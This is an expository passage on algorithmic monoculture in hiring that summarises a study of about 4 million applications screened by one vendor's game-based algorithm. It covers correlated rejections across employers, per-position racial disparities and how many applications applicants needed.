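*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether a shared algorithm shuts people out. If three firms with one vacancy each use the same ranking, the first hires the top candidate, the second the next, and the third the one after that. Three people get jobs, just as they would if the firms ranked applicants differently. This is a good argument when firms go down the list until they fill their vacancies. It does not apply when an algorithm rejects everyone below a fixed score, because a rejected applicant stays below that score however many others find work.

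Many employers screen applicants with a fixed score. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained records of about 4 million applications to 156 employers that all used one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants play online games, and an algorithm tailored to each position recommends those who score above 0.5. On average, the algorithms rejected 41.8 percent of applications. The vendor reuses each person's game results for 330 days, so one poor performance can count against an applicant for that long.

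Among people who applied to four positions, 10 percent received no recommendation. If every position had independently turned down 41.8 percent of applicants, about 3 percent would have received none. Among those who applied to exactly ten positions, 4 percent received none, compared with 0.02 percent by the same rough calculation, but this group had only 522 people, so 4 percent is about 21 of them. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison using each position's own rejection rate and still found more people rejected from every position than chance would produce.

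They contrast this with an earlier study in which researchers sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American employers. In that study, applicants were rejected by every employer as often as expected by chance, but the researchers had designed them to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so some would be rejected repeatedly even if every employer judged them separately and well. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' suitability, so the records establish that rejections were shared, but not how many were mistakes.

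In the same records, pooling the data partly hides differences between racial groups. Across all positions, the algorithms recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, and the ratio of these rates is 0.90. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 by a statistically significant margin in 10.6 percent of positions. About a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to those positions, and more even rates elsewhere did not improve their chances there.

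Applying more widely would have helped. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics score 939 of the applicants with 495 of its models, and each applicant was recommended by at least 52 of them. Since nobody applies for every job, a simulation limited people to positions like those they had actually sought. They then needed 25 applications to bring their risk of being rejected every time below 0.1 percent. If the decisions had been independent, 10 would have been enough.
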